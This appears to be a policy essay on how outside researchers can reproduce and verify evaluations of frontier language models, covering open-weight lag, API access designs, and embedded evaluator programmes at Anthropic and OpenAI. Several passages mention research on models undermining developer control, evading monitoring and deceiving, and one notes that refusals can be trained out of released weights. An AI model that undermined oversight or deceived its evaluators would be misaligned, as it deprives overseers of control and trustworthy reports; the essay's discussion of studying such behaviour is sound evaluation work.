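These figures depend on when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the lag has grown by a day each day since, although neither model's score has changed. The lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo.

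The best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about three months, which is short compared with the time research takes. In papers published in 2026 that compare language models, the median model was already 531 days old. Using the best open-weight model instead of the best closed one would add less than a fifth to that age. For most questions about how language models behave, that extra lag seems worth accepting to get results that others can repeat. The main exception is questions about what AI can do for the first time, where three months can change the answer.

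The practical lag could be longer for several reasons. An average over many tests can hide larger gaps on particular tasks. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Researchers also need the hardware to run a very large model, or have to rent it from a host. Researchers studying how training data affects behavior need a fully open model such as Olmo 3, and Raschka's estimate does not cover how far those models trail.

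A weakness of the index is that it compares closed products with open-weight models. If it treats fallbacks as Artificial Analysis's main index did for Claude Fable 5, some of the closed models' points may come from another model's answers. That would change the lag only slightly, but it shows that even a simple ranking requires some knowledge of a product's components.

### Access without downloadable weights

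A company can give outsiders more access without releasing the weights. The table compares several ways to do this. The first three would mostly require changes to current APIs.

| Arrangement | Obstacle it reduces | Who can publish results | Could a second team repeat the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An API that names the model behind each answer | Hidden components, in part | Any customer | Yes, while the same system remains available |
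| An API that gives the probability of any text | Withheld information | Any customer | Yes, while the same system remains available |
| A snapshot with a long guaranteed life | Changing versions | Any customer | Yes, until the guarantee ends |
| METR's employee-like access at Anthropic | Hidden components and withheld information | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Only if Anthropic lets the team in and has kept the same data |
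| OpenAI's embedded assessors | The same two, within an agreed scope | The assessors, after OpenAI's redactions | Only if OpenAI lets the team in and has kept the same data |

Naming the model behind each answer would be the easiest change, and a useful one. Vals AI's counts of fallbacks for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, let readers calculate how often the model succeeded alone. A full record would also list any filter that acted and any instructions the maker added, but it would not show how those instructions affected the answer. To find that out, an evaluator would have to be able to turn them off. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that companies could offer the bare language model through an API, as OpenAI once did with GPT-3, or let users customize everything around it.

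If companies also went back to letting users request the probability of any text, evaluators could run the camping test on closed models, and developers could repeat Ought's method of finding relevant paragraphs. Outsiders would still have to trust the numbers. Companies have reason to hesitate, because probabilities contain more information than text and would help anyone who wants to train a competing model on the answers.

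For a snapshot to be useful, Michaelov and colleagues ask for a version that the user can specify exactly, a commitment to keep it available long enough for most comparisons, and some assurance that the maker has kept its word. A date in the snapshot's name doesn't guarantee all of this, and they knew of no company that offered it. The commitment would also have to cover the filters and settings. The assurance might come from hardware that certifies which program it is running, which Cai and colleagues considered for hosting companies.

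An API could go further and give researchers access to a model's internal states. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a public research service in the United States, runs widely used open-weight models on its own computers and lets researchers examine their activations without downloading them. A company could in principle offer the same service for a closed model, perhaps only to approved researchers, but Michaelov and colleagues found none that did.

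### METR at Anthropic

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that information and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools.

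The new terms give METR more freedom. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that under the earlier terms Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. Anthropic can no longer veto reports, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can still require redactions.

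The first large result concerned attribution. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any increase came from AI doing the research. Nobody could answer this from an API. METR's staff, who took no payment, spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

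METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called that judgment substantially uncertain.

Readers can see these numbers, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

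METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Experts could reasonably disagree about it, so other researchers need the evidence itself to reach their own view. Readers would lose little by trusting METR's account if the evidence clearly supported one interpretation.

Even so, METR has done more with its access than endorse. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July 2026 were low. But METR also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

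In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) received non-public material for an earlier review of this argument and agreed with the conclusion, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it. The report relied on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR criticized for its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR based its agreement partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

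### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee level" access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the program but agrees that it falls short.

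| Assessor | What it will study |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether monitoring would detect it |
| Goodfire | The internal calculations of models during training |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior |

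The assessors can receive things that no API customer gets. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's list, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. With checkpoints, an evaluator can find out when in training a fault began. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model alone cannot show this, and that they also miss problems that occur while a company uses a model internally before release.

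Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. Apollo plans to publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

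Under a separate rule, Apollo may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents one person's mistaken remark from appearing as a fact about the company. It also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that exists only in people's memories, such as the reason for a change in training. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

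Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of a six-week stay at OpenAI that begins in early December. Transluce takes no payment. Its staff can read the models' raw reasoning and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and tests. They can ask for more access as they go, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

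Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on a serious problem in an internal model, but other researchers would learn nothing about it from Transluce until OpenAI released the model or changed the terms.

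### Access and evidence

Giving an evaluator access to a company does not by itself give anyone else a reason to believe the evaluator's conclusions. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction in its title and asks how to ensure that the promised access produces useful results. METR's experience at Anthropic supports the distinction, because METR had access but the public received only part of the evidence.

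*Frontier AI Auditing* defends such arrangements, arguing that companies should often keep important details confidential and that interpreting those details takes expert judgment anyway. In many other industries, independent auditors examine private information and publish conclusions that outsiders rely on.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Her reasons are that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would no longer have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. Publication would also let other companies try the same safety methods and let outside scientists judge which evaluators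 do good work.

Cotra's argument seems stronger for now. Auditors can rely on private evidence when their profession agrees on what counts as adequate evidence. Disagreements about how to attribute even one failed run to a step suggest that AI evaluators don't yet have such agreement. But meeting Cotra's standard is still not enough to allow reproduction. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, described its methods in an appendix but did not include the prompts or code, so readers could assess the reasoning but could not run the same analysis.

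According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An embedded team could improve repeatability by leaving its prompts, code and exact list of checkpoints with the company, so that a second team could run the same tests later. The second team would then depend on the company to have kept these materials and to give it access.

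That dependence affects the first team too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports a concern that evaluators need to stay on good terms with companies because companies grant access voluntarily. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may soften a finding even if the company applies no pressure. Legal rights of access could reduce this problem, but current rules are vague. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

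### The costs of releasing weights

If the developer released the weights, anyone with enough computing power could test the model, publish the results and give another team the same copy without needing permission. The main argument against releasing the weights of the most capable models is that some people would use them to cause harm.

Many of a closed model's safeguards are outside its weights. If Anthropic had published the weights of Claude Fable 5 without its filters, everyone would have had at least the abilities the company reserved for Mythos 5 users. Models also learn in training to refuse some requests, but anyone with the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing.

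A company also cannot take back a model once people have downloaded its weights. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 during the government's restrictions and bring it back with stronger safeguards. Moonshot AI could publish a safer version of Kimi K3, but people who had downloaded the original would still have it. Researchers can therefore repeat a test on a downloaded model years later, but criminals can also keep using it after its maker discovers that it is dangerous.

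Because a company cannot take back weights it has released, there is a case for withholding them at first when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. But waiting means that outside researchers cannot investigate the model's internal faults during the period when most people are using it.

Because open-weight models lag closed ones by only a short time, releasing a closed model's weights may add little danger, but a general capability index isn't enough to establish this. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Fable 5.1 on such an index, yet one of them could still be much better at finding software flaws or giving advice on biology. Judging the added risk of releasing Fable's weights would take tests of those abilities with the safeguards off, which outsiders can run on Kimi but not on Fable.

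Some conclusions don't require a public release. A stable API would be enough to repeat most benchmark scores, and one that returned full probabilities would support many explanations of behavior. Downloadable weights are most valuable for studying internal calculations freely and for checking that an API serves the advertised model.

The case for publishing a closed model's weights also gets stronger as the model ages. OpenAI withdrew Codex, its code-writing model, in 2023, and far stronger open-weight models are now available to anyone. Publishing Codex's weights would probably give criminals nothing new, and it would let researchers rerun the experiments that used it. OpenAI might still have commercial reasons to refuse, but the risk of misuse would be a weak reason.
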